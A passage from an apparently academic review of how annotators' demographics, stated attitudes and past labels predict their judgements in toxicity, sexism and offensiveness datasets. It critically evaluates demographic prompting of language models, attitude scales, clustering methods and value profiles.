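| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

Stereotyping explains the result on women well. The model rates comments as more offensive when it answers as a woman, although women's real ratings are almost exactly average. Stereotyping explains the result on Black annotators less completely, because they do give higher offensiveness ratings. The profile exaggerates this difference by about half, but if the models started from the average of all annotators, adding the profile would still reduce their error from 0.21 to 0.11 points.

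The Black profile lowers similarity mainly because it raises offensiveness ratings that are already too high. The more a profile raised these ratings, the more similarity fell (a correlation of −0.93). The models' politeness ratings start too low, averaging about 2.5 compared with 3.3 for people, so raising them usually increases similarity. The Asian profile also raises them, even though Asian annotators give lower politeness ratings than average. A change in similarity therefore partly reflects a model's starting point. Adjusting the models to match the overall average first would give a clearer test of how well they represent each group.

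Occhipinti and colleagues compared 11 pairs of models that differ only in instruction tuning, and the results suggest that it causes the uneven effects. But this isn't a good reason to use base models, because their similarity without profiles was 0.077 lower than instruction-tuned models', and adding profiles raised it by only 0.014 on average.

### Groups instead of individuals

A defender of demographic prompting could reply that it is better suited to estimating a group's answers than to predicting an individual's, because a prompted model gives the same distribution of answers for everyone with the same profile. Averaging over a group also cancels out individual quirks, as Wang and colleagues argued.

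The reply is right about what prompting could do, but these studies give it little support. Sun and colleagues scored models against group averages, and Occhipinti and colleagues scored them against group distributions. In both studies, naming a group improved results for some models and groups and worsened them for others. Beck and colleagues found improved label distributions, but this is weak support because borrowed profiles produced the same improvement. The models may have some relevant knowledge, since with the profiles in the table they put Black, Asian and White annotators in the right order on offensiveness, though in the wrong order on politeness.

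These are not very good tests of group distributions, though, because each distribution comes from so few people. Many of the Black and Asian distributions that Occhipinti and colleagues used contain a single label. Scoring against single labels can favor a model that gets the group's distribution wrong. If 60% of a group would rate a comment 5 and the rest would rate it 1, a model that outputs exactly those shares gets an average similarity of 0.52, while a model that puts all its probability on 5 gets 0.60.

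DICES-350 would allow a better test because every annotator rated every conversation. Movva and colleagues compared GPT-4 with DICES annotators but did not use demographic prompts. Alipour and colleagues summarise the result as showing no clear demographic alignment, while Schäfer and colleagues describe significant disparities between groups.

Training on relevant labels may work better than prompting. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a behavioural experiment by Gao and colleagues in which fine-tuned models matched the distribution of human outcomes well and prompted models did not. When Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on DEMO, predictions also improved, but mainly for annotators whose labels the model had already seen.

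More capable models might also do better. The studies here that tested whether naming a group improves predictions used InstructGPT, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and open models with up to 70 billion parameters, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Schäfer and colleagues tested the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but didn't score the answers to their demographic prompts against people's labels. In the experiments of Occhipinti and colleagues, a model's size had almost no correlation (0.016) with how much it benefited from profiles.

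## Stated beliefs and attitudes as predictors

Demographics may predict labels poorly because people of the same age or race hold different views. If so, grouping annotators by their views should predict labels better. The in-group similarity assumption would then apply to people who share a belief, and it could hold or fail in the same five senses. Researchers usually measure a belief by asking people how much they agree with several statements and averaging the answers into a score.

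### Beliefs about race and speech

Some of the strongest associations come from *Annotators with Attitudes*, in which Maarten Sap and colleagues gave American annotators seven attitude scales. The scale for racist beliefs includes the statement "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States," and the free-speech scale includes "People should be allowed to say things that others may consider offensive."

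In the first of two studies, 641 people rated the same 15 posts and then completed all the scales. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords. The table shows how people's scores correlate with their average rating of the anti-Black posts. For gender and race, Sap and colleagues report differences between group means in standard deviations, which are converted here to correlations.

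| | High score means | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Denying racial inequality or resenting minorities | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Harm of hate speech | Thinking that offensive language harms minorities | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Free offensive speech | Opposing limits on offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | Valuing social justice and equality | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Empathy | Sharing other people's feelings | 0.29 | 0.29 |
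| Traditionalism | Valuing obedience, elders and customs | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Language purism | Disliking "incorrect" English | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Politics | Being conservative | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Gender | Being a woman | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Race | Being Black rather than White | 0.10 | Not significant |

Racist beliefs explain about 33% of the variance in how racist people found these posts, compared with 19% for politics and 3% for gender. Politics and racist beliefs overlap a lot, with a correlation of 0.70. The partial correlation gives the association between a predictor $x$ and the ratings $y$ when a second predictor $z$ stays constant:

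$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The correlation for politics shrinks from −0.44 to −0.06 when racist beliefs are held constant, while the correlation for racist beliefs shrinks only from −0.57 to −0.41 when politics is held constant. So a liberal and a conservative with the same score for racist beliefs would, on average, find these posts about equally racist. This is the strongest evidence for using attitudes as predictors, because politics seems to matter here mainly as a proxy for a belief.

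The 33% is too high for individual labels, though, because averaging five ratings cancels some of the variation in how each person rates different posts. If stable differences between people account for a quarter to a half of the disagreement about single posts, racist beliefs would explain roughly 13% to 20% of that disagreement. The order of the questions may also have inflated the figure, since someone who has just called five posts racist may not want to say that discrimination is no longer a problem.

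The second study was closer to ordinary annotation. Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, and two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. They reduced each attitude scale to the one statement that had correlated best with the ratings in the first study. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but politics, gender and race were not significantly associated with those ratings.

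The same belief can raise ratings on some texts and lower them on others. In the first study, people with more racist beliefs rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09), although Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them. In the second study, conservatives rated such posts as both more racist and more offensive. For swearwords, traditionalism was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. A model that adjusts ratings by the same amount for a given belief on every text would miss most of these differences.

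### Sexism and moral values

Vitsakis and Konstas, two of the critics of the in-group similarity assumption, have also tested attitudes themselves. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had 43 crowd workers in the UK relabel 1,600 posts from two datasets on sexism and misogyny. The workers also completed scales for three attitudes:

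- right-wing authoritarianism, which involves support for tradition and cultural conservatism
- social dominance orientation, which is a preference for hierarchies between groups
- hostile neosexism, which includes opposition to policies meant to improve women's position

A logistic regression with an intercept for each annotator gave the following effects on the log-odds of the label "sexist". Each effect is relative to people with moderate scores or, for gender, to women.

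| | Effect | Standard error | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | +2.61 | 0.96 | 0.039 |
| Very high authoritarianism | +0.73 | 1.21 | 0.822 |
| High social dominance | −1.71 | 0.69 | 0.039 |
| High neosexism | −1.54 | 0.60 | 0.039 |
| Men | +1.16 | 0.54 | 0.073 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that attitudes affect the labels and present the result for gender as further evidence that demographics often don't. That reading of the gender result seems too strong. Before correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.032 for gender and 0.010 for neosexism, a small difference with so few people.

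The authoritarianism result is also odd. People with high scores have about 14 times the odds of answering "sexist" as people with moderate scores, but the 95% interval runs from 2 to 89. People with very high scores have only about twice the odds, which could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest uneven group sizes as a possible reason. The workers also hardly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02), so the attitudes mostly predict how often someone answers "sexist", not which posts they give that answer for.

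D3CODE has moral questionnaire scores for a hundred times as many annotators. Davani and colleagues grouped these annotators by their scores into six clusters. They then compared the clusters with the eight regions using the group association index, which is above 1 if people agree more with their own group than with outsiders.

Living in the same region was a better sign of similar labelling than having a similar moral profile. The regions had indices from 1.00 to 1.36, with an average of about 1.18. The moral clusters ranged from 0.75 to 1.46, but four of the six were within 0.05 of 1, and the average was about 1.05.

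The clustering may be partly responsible for this. People in one cluster agreed the most with the statements for all six values, and people in another agreed the least with most of them. Such clusters could separate people who readily agree with questionnaire statements from people who don't, whatever their values. The cluster with the highest index is hard to interpret because the paper describes its members both as agreeing with the moral statements and as having low scores on every value.

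In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a companion analysis of the same ratings, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) examined each value separately. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. They conclude that individual moral values play a crucial role, but the 39.5% includes every lasting difference between people, including how they use the rating scale.

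The effect of the values themselves is much smaller. A person who scores one point above their country's average on care gives ratings 0.14 points higher. For purity, the increase is 0.05. If we assume that care scores within a country have a standard deviation of 0.8, which is plausible for a scale from 1 to 5, care contributes a variance of $(0.14\times0.8)^2\approx0.013$. The total variance in ratings is around 1.8, so care explains less than 1% of it and about a fiftieth of the differences between individuals. This makes care little help in predicting a label, although its effect is probably real, since it was also the only characteristic whose effect held up by itself in both halves of the data when Maurer and colleagues analysed them.

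### Survey answers in predictive models

None of these associations shows that attitudes improve predictions for labels a model hasn't seen. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, using the toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues. They prompted two language models, Mistral and GPT-3.5, with different information about the annotator. They also trained small networks on text embeddings of the same information from a smaller and a larger OpenAI model. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 4.

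| Information besides the comment | Mistral | GPT-3.5 | Small embedding | Large embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Survey answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Past ratings | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Past ratings and survey answers | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
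| All three | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Survey answers reduced the error by 0.055 on average, twice as much as demographics did. Fleisig and colleagues had found no difference between the two on the same dataset.

The results for the prompted models are more interesting than those for the trained networks. Few people in this dataset share a full set of survey answers, so a trained network could learn to recognise individual annotators from them. A prompted model can't do this when its prompt contains only survey answers and none of the annotator's ratings. Some of the prompted models' gain could come from the longer prompt, but demographics also lengthen the prompt and helped less.

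However, Jaggi and colleagues count political stance and the importance of religion as demographics, and their survey answers include which forums and social media people use. Their comparison is therefore not quite between beliefs and demographics.

They also replaced people's real demographics with guesses from their survey answers, and the results were nearly as good for three of the four models. They take this as a sign that demographics add little to survey answers. The table supports this interpretation for those three models, where adding real demographics to past ratings and survey answers reduced the error by only 0.01.

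For the large embedding, real demographics reduced the error from 0.69 to 0.61, a sizable drop. But the same model did worse with past ratings and survey answers together (0.69) than with past ratings alone (0.66). More information shouldn't hurt this much, so differences of a few hundredths between this model's results may be noise.

Jiang and colleagues had less consistent results when they added short descriptions of annotators' demographics and attitudes to the input of fine-tuned models. Macro F1 on individual labels rose from 63.8 to 65.8 for Flan-T5, but fell from 59.2 to 52.6 for Mistral and from 50.3 to 43.4 for Llama 3. Because the descriptions combine demographics and attitudes, these changes cannot be attributed to attitudes specifically.

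### Shared views and different answers

People who share a broad outlook can still disagree on specific questions. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) examined answers to Pew Research Center opinion polls on 15 topics, with about 100 questions per topic. One of their examples compares two Asian women who are both political independents. One says it is essential that gun owners with children keep all their guns unloaded, while the other says this is important but not essential.

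Two people with the same demographics typically agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.4 to 0.5. Hwang and colleagues conclude that demographics are not enough to model a person. But kappa can be this high just because some answers are popular with everyone, and we can't tell how much shared demographics matter without the kappa for people with different demographics.

Hwang and colleagues also report that around 80% of pairs of people who gave similar answers had different ideologies. But 80% of randomly chosen pairs would also differ if there were five equally common ideologies. The researchers note that people with similar ideologies are more likely to share opinions.

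Their prediction test is more convincing. They asked GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) to predict individual respondents' answers. It was right 43% of the time with no information about the person and 47% with their demographics and ideology. With only the person's eight most relevant previous answers, it was right 52% of the time, and with all of this information, 54%. So ideology helps, but it leaves out a good deal of what a person's more specific opinions reveal.

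A second difficulty is that questionnaires may not measure what guides people's behaviour. Vitsakis and colleagues raise this objection, and psychologists have proposed several reasons for it. According to *Same same, but different*, a study of tasks that measure cognitive biases, Dang and colleagues (2020) point out that behavioural tasks and questionnaires involve different processes. A task records performance, such as reaction times, while a questionnaire asks people to reflect on their performance. *Stable and momentary psychosocial correlates of everyday smoking* cites them for the point that psychologists design many tasks so that everyone reacts in the same way, which leaves few differences between people for a questionnaire to predict.

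Correlations between self-reports and behavior can be very low. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, self-reported self-control correlated at 0.19 with a new self-control task, which is under 4% of the variance, and had no significant relation to the conventional tasks.

The first reason seems weak for annotation, because rating a comment from "not offensive" to "extremely offensive" is itself a stated judgement, much more like answering a questionnaire than pressing a button quickly. The second applies better, because annotation guidelines also exist to make people respond alike. Davani and colleagues gave half their participants a definition of extremely offensive language, and regional differences were smaller in that half.

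*Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that questionnaires predicted French students' behaviour and school outcomes better than a behavioural task did.

Answers also depend on a question's format. In *Rating scales* (1991), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to rate their success in life on an 11-point scale, numbered either from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5, with the same end labels in both versions. On the first scale, 34% of people chose a value from 0 to 5, while only 13% chose the equivalent values on the second. People apparently took 0 to mean a lack of success and −5 to mean failure.

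The direction of this effect isn't reliable. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) report the same change of numbers in a climate change survey in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, where people chose the lower end *more* often with negative numbers. When asked about climate change's effect on people around the world, 82% picked a value below the midpoint on the −5 to +5 scale, against 71% on the other scale. They suggest that negative numbers may have suited a topic that people already saw as bad.

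This matters less for predicting labels within one dataset. If everyone answers the same form and the numbers shift all the scores by the same amount, the correlation with the labels stays the same. It becomes a problem when a model trained on one questionnaire receives scores from another, or when a prompt describes someone as having "high" authoritarianism and the cutoff depends on the form.

### Attitudes that restate the label

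A strong correlation between an attitude and a label can also be nearly circular. One of the anti-Black posts in the first study by Sap and colleagues begins, "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal." Someone who agrees that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem has already endorsed nearly the same claim, so it isn't surprising that they don't call the post racist. Similarly, another post asks why there is no White history month, and the scale for racist beliefs includes the view that minorities are too demanding about equal rights.

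The order of the correlations fits this explanation. They are highest for beliefs about race and about the harm of hate speech, lower for empathy, and lowest for language purism. When the posts are in African American English and express no view about race, the share of variance that racist beliefs explain drops from 33% to under 1%. (Some of that drop may occur because few people find such posts racist in the first place.)

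The most specific question about an annotator's beliefs would be whether a particular comment should be removed. The answer would predict the annotator's toxicity label very well, but it would take about as much work to collect as the label and would be useful for only that comment. A general belief predicts each label less well, but it applies to thousands of comments and can help explain why someone finds them toxic.

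Suppose empathy correlates at 0.5 with the view that hate speech is harmful, and that view correlates at 0.8 with the labels. If empathy affects the labels only through that view, its correlation with them is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. The view would then explain 64% of the variance in the labels and empathy 16%, even though empathy comes earlier in the causal chain.

Poll answers are more useful predictors when their questions are similar to the new one. Hwang and colleagues chose the most relevant earlier answers by comparing the text of each with the new question. With three of these answers alone, GPT-3 reached 51% accuracy, the same as with demographics, ideology and up to 16 unselected answers. A questionnaire for annotators could use questions specific enough to predict labels on a topic but general enough to cover many texts.

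A question can be closely related to a labeling task without restating the answer, which is easier to see when the task has correct answers. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) had 20 student assistants label about 10,500 images for *dopanim*, a dataset of animals that are easy to confuse. The students chose among 15 species, including jaguars, leopards and cheetahs, and chose correctly about 67% of the time. Before labeling, they rated their own interest in and knowledge of wildlife and answered six factual questions, such as which vertebrate lives longest (the Greenland shark).

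Students who did well on the factual questions also labelled images more accurately, as did those who gave the same answer when they saw an image twice. Students can't tell whether a photo shows a leopard from what they know about Greenland sharks, so this association isn't circular. The factual questions also test knowledge instead of asking people to judge their own. Toxicity has no agreed answer key, so a questionnaire can at best predict in which direction someone will differ from others.

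Herde and colleagues then added the questionnaire data, along with information such as labelling speed and consistency, to a model that learns the correct species from several annotators' labels. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points in five of seven versions of the dataset, and they conclude that such metadata can improve training. But each gain was smaller than the standard deviation across training runs. The model also had between about 500 and 2,600 labels from the average student, so the questionnaire may have added little information.

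## Describing annotators by their past labels instead

The most direct evidence of how someone will label is how they have labelled before. Three recent methods describe annotators by their past labels alone, so they don't depend on people of the same age or politics annotating alike. Each annotator must still be consistent, because otherwise their earlier labels wouldn't help predict later ones.

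### Clustering what a model has learned about people

Vitsakis and colleagues, who object to grouping people by metadata, tested their own method on two datasets. In the first, 784 crowd workers judged whether sentences from news articles were politically biased. In the second, 398 people said whether they agreed with sentences about global warming. The method has five steps:

1. Train a model to predict each person's label from the text and an annotator ID, without metadata.
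2. For each pair of text and annotator, take the numbers that the model computes just before its prediction. Vitsakis and colleagues call these a behavioural embedding.
3. Compress each embedding to two numbers with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
4. Sort the points into clusters with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres.
5. Look up the politics and education of the people in each cluster, and count the cluster as "prototypical" if their mix differs from the whole dataset's by more than a threshold of 10%.

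Each point is one person's judgement of one text, so Dev's labels could fall into several clusters, which Vitsakis and colleagues call "voices".

Their best configuration sorted the media-bias labels into 19 clusters. Seven differed markedly from the full dataset in politics, and four in education. In one cluster, 64% of the labels came from left-leaning people, who make up 44.3% of the annotators. In the global-warming data, one cluster was 66% Republican, compared with 21% of the full dataset.

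Training uses no metadata, but Vitsakis and colleagues use metadata to check the clusters and to help choose the best configuration. Replacing UMAP with a simpler technique, principal component analysis, separated the clusters just as well (a silhouette score of 0.54 against 0.53, where 1 is perfect). But only 15.0% of those clusters stood out in their members' politics, so the researchers preferred UMAP. Some outside check is necessary, but metadata are an awkward choice for a method motivated by distrust of them. A cluster of people who share a real viewpoint but no recorded attribute would count as a failure.

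The check is also easy to pass by chance, because small clusters rarely have the same mix of people as the whole dataset. With a different model and clustering algorithm, Vitsakis and colleagues got 862 clusters from the media-bias data, and every one was prototypical in both politics and education. A similar run on the global-warming data gave 407 clusters. These counts are close to the numbers of annotators, 784 and 398, so the clustering may simply have separated individuals, and a cluster of one person's labels always differs from the dataset's overall mix of politics. Vitsakis and colleagues acknowledge that annotator IDs may give the model an easier signal to learn than behaviour. Shuffling the metadata among annotators would show how many of the 19 clusters stand out by chance.

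### Clustering people who agree

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, cluster the annotators themselves. If $S_{ab}$ is the set of items that annotators $a$ and $b$ both labelled, their similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\kappa\big(\{Y_{a,i}\}_{i\in S_{ab}},\,\{Y_{b,i}\}_{i\in S_{ab}}\big),\qquad \kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If Dev and Gus agree on 15 of 20 comments and each calls half of them toxic, then $p_o=0.75$, $p_e=0.5$ and their similarity is 0.5. (For tasks in which one text can have several labels, Belay and colleagues divide the number of labels both people chose by the number that either chose.)

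The distance between two people is one minus their similarity, and K-means uses these distances to form the clusters. The number of clusters is the smallest number of labels that any item has, usually three. Each cluster's label for an item is the majority vote of its members. Models then learn these labels as if each cluster were one annotator, and the final answer is the majority of the predicted cluster labels.

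Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, most of them in African languages. In 25 of these, the same few people labelled everything, so each person was already their own cluster. The table shows macro F1 scores averaged over the other 15. For comparison, a model trained on majority labels averaged 52.7.

| Training labels | Separate models | One shared output layer | Shared encoder, separate heads |
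|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's | 51.8 | 54.9 | 57.2 |
| Each cluster's | 61.4 | 65.0 | 64.1 |

Clustering does better with all three designs, but some of the models it beats had barely learned anything. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of the labels are "neutral", and the majority-label model scored 26.5, exactly what always answering "neutral" would score. It also did no better than a constant answer on two other datasets. Without these three datasets, clusters' lead over individual annotators in the last column shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.9.

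The remaining lead may come from having more data per output. One annotator of the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data gave only 676 labels, while the smallest cluster had 1,266 training labels. A comparison with random clusters of the same sizes, which would also pool labels, would show whether it matters that the people in a cluster agree. Orlikowski and colleagues ran the same test on demographic groups by shuffling them.

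Belay and colleagues scored all the models against majority labels, so the results don't show whether clustering helps predict Dev's own labels.

The method also needs people to have labelled the same items. In the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, a typical person rated 20 comments, each also rated by four others, and so shares a comment with at most 80 of the other 17,279 people. More than 99% of the similarities between people would be missing.

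### Describing a person's values in words

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by turning each person's ratings into a short description called a value profile. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads some of the person's past ratings and lists values or beliefs that might explain them. One profile includes "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and "Narrow definition of toxicity". A second model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, learns to predict the person's other ratings from the profile and the text being rated.

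The second model trains on half of the raters and predicts the ratings of the other half. A value profile therefore can't improve the predictions by identifying a rater from the training data, as demographic profiles could in many earlier studies.

To compare ways of describing a rater, Sorensen and colleagues measure usable information, which is how much a description reduces log loss on held-out ratings. They train one model with the description $g(a)$ of each annotator and one with the text alone:

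$$I_g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,i)}\Big[\ln P_g\big(Y_{a,i}\mid i,\,g(a)\big)-\ln P_{\varnothing}\big(Y_{a,i}\mid i\big)\Big]$$

The sum covers the $N$ held-out ratings. Suppose the text-only model gives a probability of 37.5% to Dev's answer, "not toxic", and the model with his profile gives 60%. This rating then adds $\ln(0.6/0.375)\approx0.47$ nats to the sum. A rating adds a negative amount if the profile lowers the probability of the annotator's actual answer.

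The table shows usable information for three of the datasets. OpinionQA contains Americans' answers to opinion polls, the toxicity ratings are a sample from Kumar and colleagues, and the safety ratings are from DICES-990.

| Description of the rater | OpinionQA | Toxicity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded metadata | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Best single attribute | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
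| Value profile | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Value profile and metadata | 0.158 | 0.059 | 0.070 |
| 1 past rating | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Up to 4 past ratings | 0.081 | 0.047 | 0.066 |
| Up to 8 past ratings | 0.117 | 0.069 | 0.089 |
| Up to 16 past ratings | 0.143 | 0.069 | 0.105 |
| Up to 32 past ratings | 0.158 | 0.079 | – |

Past ratings contain the most information, followed by value profiles and then demographics. The profiles preserve 71% to 76% of the information in the ratings on these three datasets. They preserve 94% on a fourth, ValuePrism, but its "raters" are abstract values, rights and duties rather than people. On toxicity, past ratings raised accuracy from 70.5% to 76.3%, value profiles to 74.8% and metadata to 70.7%.

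OpinionQA is the exception to this ranking. Its demographics contain slightly more information than value profiles, mostly because political ideology and party predict answers to political questions so well. Value profiles capture some of the same information. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted the raters by profile, using only their answers, one cluster consisted mostly of self-described liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives.

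Sorensen and colleagues also report that value profiles and demographics together generally predict best. Their figures support this for OpinionQA, where the combination predicts as well as 32 past answers do, and for a small dataset of British opinions. On toxicity and safety, adding demographics to the profiles made no real difference, and past ratings did better than the combination.

The toxicity column also reports how well full profiles from this dataset work on new annotators, which the studies where demographics seemed to help did not test. The gain is close to zero, even though the metadata include politics, media habits and views on toxic comments. This is probably an underestimate, because the importance of religion adds 0.010 by itself while all 18 variables together add only 0.003, which suggests that the model had trouble learning from so many at once. Even 0.010 is only a sixth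 of the gain from a value profile.

How much information a value profile preserves depends on the model that writes it. Profiles from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 preserved only 18% of the information on toxicity, and on safety, predictions were worse with these profiles than with no profile.

### How many past labels are enough

On the toxicity and safety tasks, a single past rating is more informative than any recorded attribute. On OpinionQA, it takes between four and eight past answers to match political ideology and between eight and 16 to match all the demographics. For political questions, asking about ideology therefore takes less effort than collecting labels, but for toxicity even one label is more informative than a questionnaire of this kind.

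Eight ratings per person provide 74% to 87% of the information available from the largest number tested. Both rating counts are maximums, since people with fewer ratings to spare supplied only those.

A simple calculation gives a similar curve. If a share $\rho$ of the disagreement about texts comes from lasting differences in strictness, the average of $n$ labels captures this much of the variance in people's strictness:

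$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With the earlier estimate of 0.24 for offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, this is 24% for one label, 56% for four, 72% for eight and 91% for 32. So a handful of labels is enough to tell whether someone is strict. Learning a habit that shows up only on certain texts, such as comments about immigrants, takes more labels, because most of a person's labels are on other texts.

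Which texts a person labels may therefore matter as much as how many. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* cites a finding by Kanclerz and colleagues (2021) that a few labels on highly controversial texts were enough for a model to significantly outperform a general one. This makes sense, because we learn nothing about a person from a label that everyone would have given.

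Labels from other tasks can help too. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, showed a language model how a person had labelled sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics, and asked it to predict which values that person would see in a text. Examples of all four kinds helped more than examples of any one kind.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, seem to find the opposite of what Sorensen and colleagues found. They tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and checked which annotators got the worst predictions. Prediction errors were not significantly larger for people who had labelled less of a dataset. They take this as evidence that people who withhold their data will not get worse predictions than people who share a lot.

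That conclusion is too strong. They compared different people, and those who label a lot may differ in other ways from those who label little. Also, some of the 15 algorithms are baselines that predict averages. Sorensen and colleagues tested this more directly by varying how many past ratings the model could use for the same raters, and more ratings usually helped.

The methods also differ in how many labels they need. A value profile can start from two ratings because the second model has already learned from other people how values relate to ratings. A classifier trained separately on a few annotators lacks this prior learning. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Alvarez Nogales and Araque, in which scarce labels made the predictions for individual annotators vary widely. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* concludes that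 the number of labels needed per group is an empirical question, though budgets usually limit how many can be collected.

### Viewpoint, strictness or carelessness

People can label alike just because they are equally strict, even if they don't share a view of what makes a text toxic. Conversely, suppose a strict annotator calls 80% of comments toxic and a lenient one calls 40% toxic, all of which the strict one also calls toxic. They never disagree about which comments are worse, but they give the same label only 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce 44% agreement, so their kappa is just 0.29. Clustering annotators by agreement would tend to put these two in different groups.

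For the safety ratings, Sorensen and colleagues replaced each person's own profile with whichever of a few shared profiles best fitted their past ratings. Two shared profiles, one describing high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to negativity, preserved 60% of the information in the ratings. Four preserved 88%, more than the 71% that people's own profiles preserved. The four groups had almost the same mix of gender, age, race, education and country. Most of what the model could learn about these raters therefore seems to be how much they tolerate. For the toxicity ratings, two shared profiles preserved nothing and eight preserved 46%, so people appear to differ in more complicated ways when they judge toxicity.

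Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, cluster the annotators of the sexism data by strictness. They calculate how often each person answers "sexist", how often the person agrees with the majority, and how evenly the person's answers split between yes and no. The 348 English-language annotators form three clusters, whose members call 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist on average. None of the five demographic attributes is significantly associated with cluster membership. Mohammadi and colleagues treat the clusters as perspectives, but the three measures contain no information about *which* tweets a person finds sexist, so two people who both call 64% of tweets sexist could have quite different ideas of sexism.

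Mohammadi and colleagues then fine-tuned one language model per cluster. The models matched their clusters' majority labels with an average macro F1 of about 80, compared with 63 for prompts that only described the clusters. The test annotators were not in the training data, but the researchers had assigned them to clusters using the same labels the models had to predict. For an annotator with no labels yet, nobody would know which of the three models to use.

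One of their training methods also shows how a model can exaggerate a cluster's tendencies. It trained each model to prefer its own cluster's label on tweets where the clusters disagreed. The model for the strictest cluster then labeled 95% of tweets sexist, while the model for the most lenient cluster labeled 1.5% sexist. Adding tweets on which the clusters agreed largely fixed this.

Careless annotators are also a problem for clustering. Someone who labels at random has a kappa of about zero with everyone. If K-means uses each person's distances to all the others as coordinates, as is common, careless annotators look alike because they are all equally far from everyone. They could then form their own cluster and get one of the three votes.

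Carelessness also complicates the other main result of Lowmanstone and colleagues, that algorithms predict people less accurately the more those people disagree with others. The researchers suggest that people with unpopular opinions may be harder to model. This would be a serious problem, because representing such people is a large part of the reason to model individuals. But people who answer at random also disagree with others, and no algorithm could predict their answers. Checking whether dissenters give the same answers when asked again would help distinguish the two groups.

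*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) prompts a language model to summarise an annotator's strictness, uncertainty and quirks, along with the criteria behind their judgements. Such a summary describes what past labels reveal more accurately than a list of values does, although the prompt was designed for data with only four annotators and about 250 to 300 training examples from each.

### Annotators with no labels yet

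All three methods need some labels from a new annotator, but they differ in what else they require. The model of Vitsakis and colleagues needs further training to learn about a new ID. So do the annotator embeddings in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023), which predict a person's labels from behaviour observed during training. Agreement-based clustering can place new people only after they have labelled some of the same items as others. Value profiles need no retraining, and the person's first ratings can be on any texts.

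To predict an annotator's first label, a model can use only the text and whatever else is known about the person. Demographics can serve as a prior here, as in the earlier example of parents and non-parents.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) takes its profiles from a questionnaire instead. A representative sample of 959 Americans read 57 short descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to themselves. The answers give a score for each of 19 values, relative to the respondent's own average. Without this adjustment, someone who agrees readily with everything would appear to hold every value strongly, a problem that may have distorted the moral clusters in D3CODE. The questionnaire can profile people who haven't labelled anything, but predicting their labels again depends on how well stated values predict labelling.

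### What an inferred profile reveals

People who rate comments for pay haven't necessarily agreed to have someone work out their values. Sorensen and colleagues raise this concern themselves, and suggest that people might write their own profiles or choose in an interview what to disclose. Grouping raters under a few shared profiles would also expose less about each person. The OpinionQA clusters separated liberals from conservatives even though the input included no question about ideology, so leaving demographics out of a dataset doesn't keep them private.

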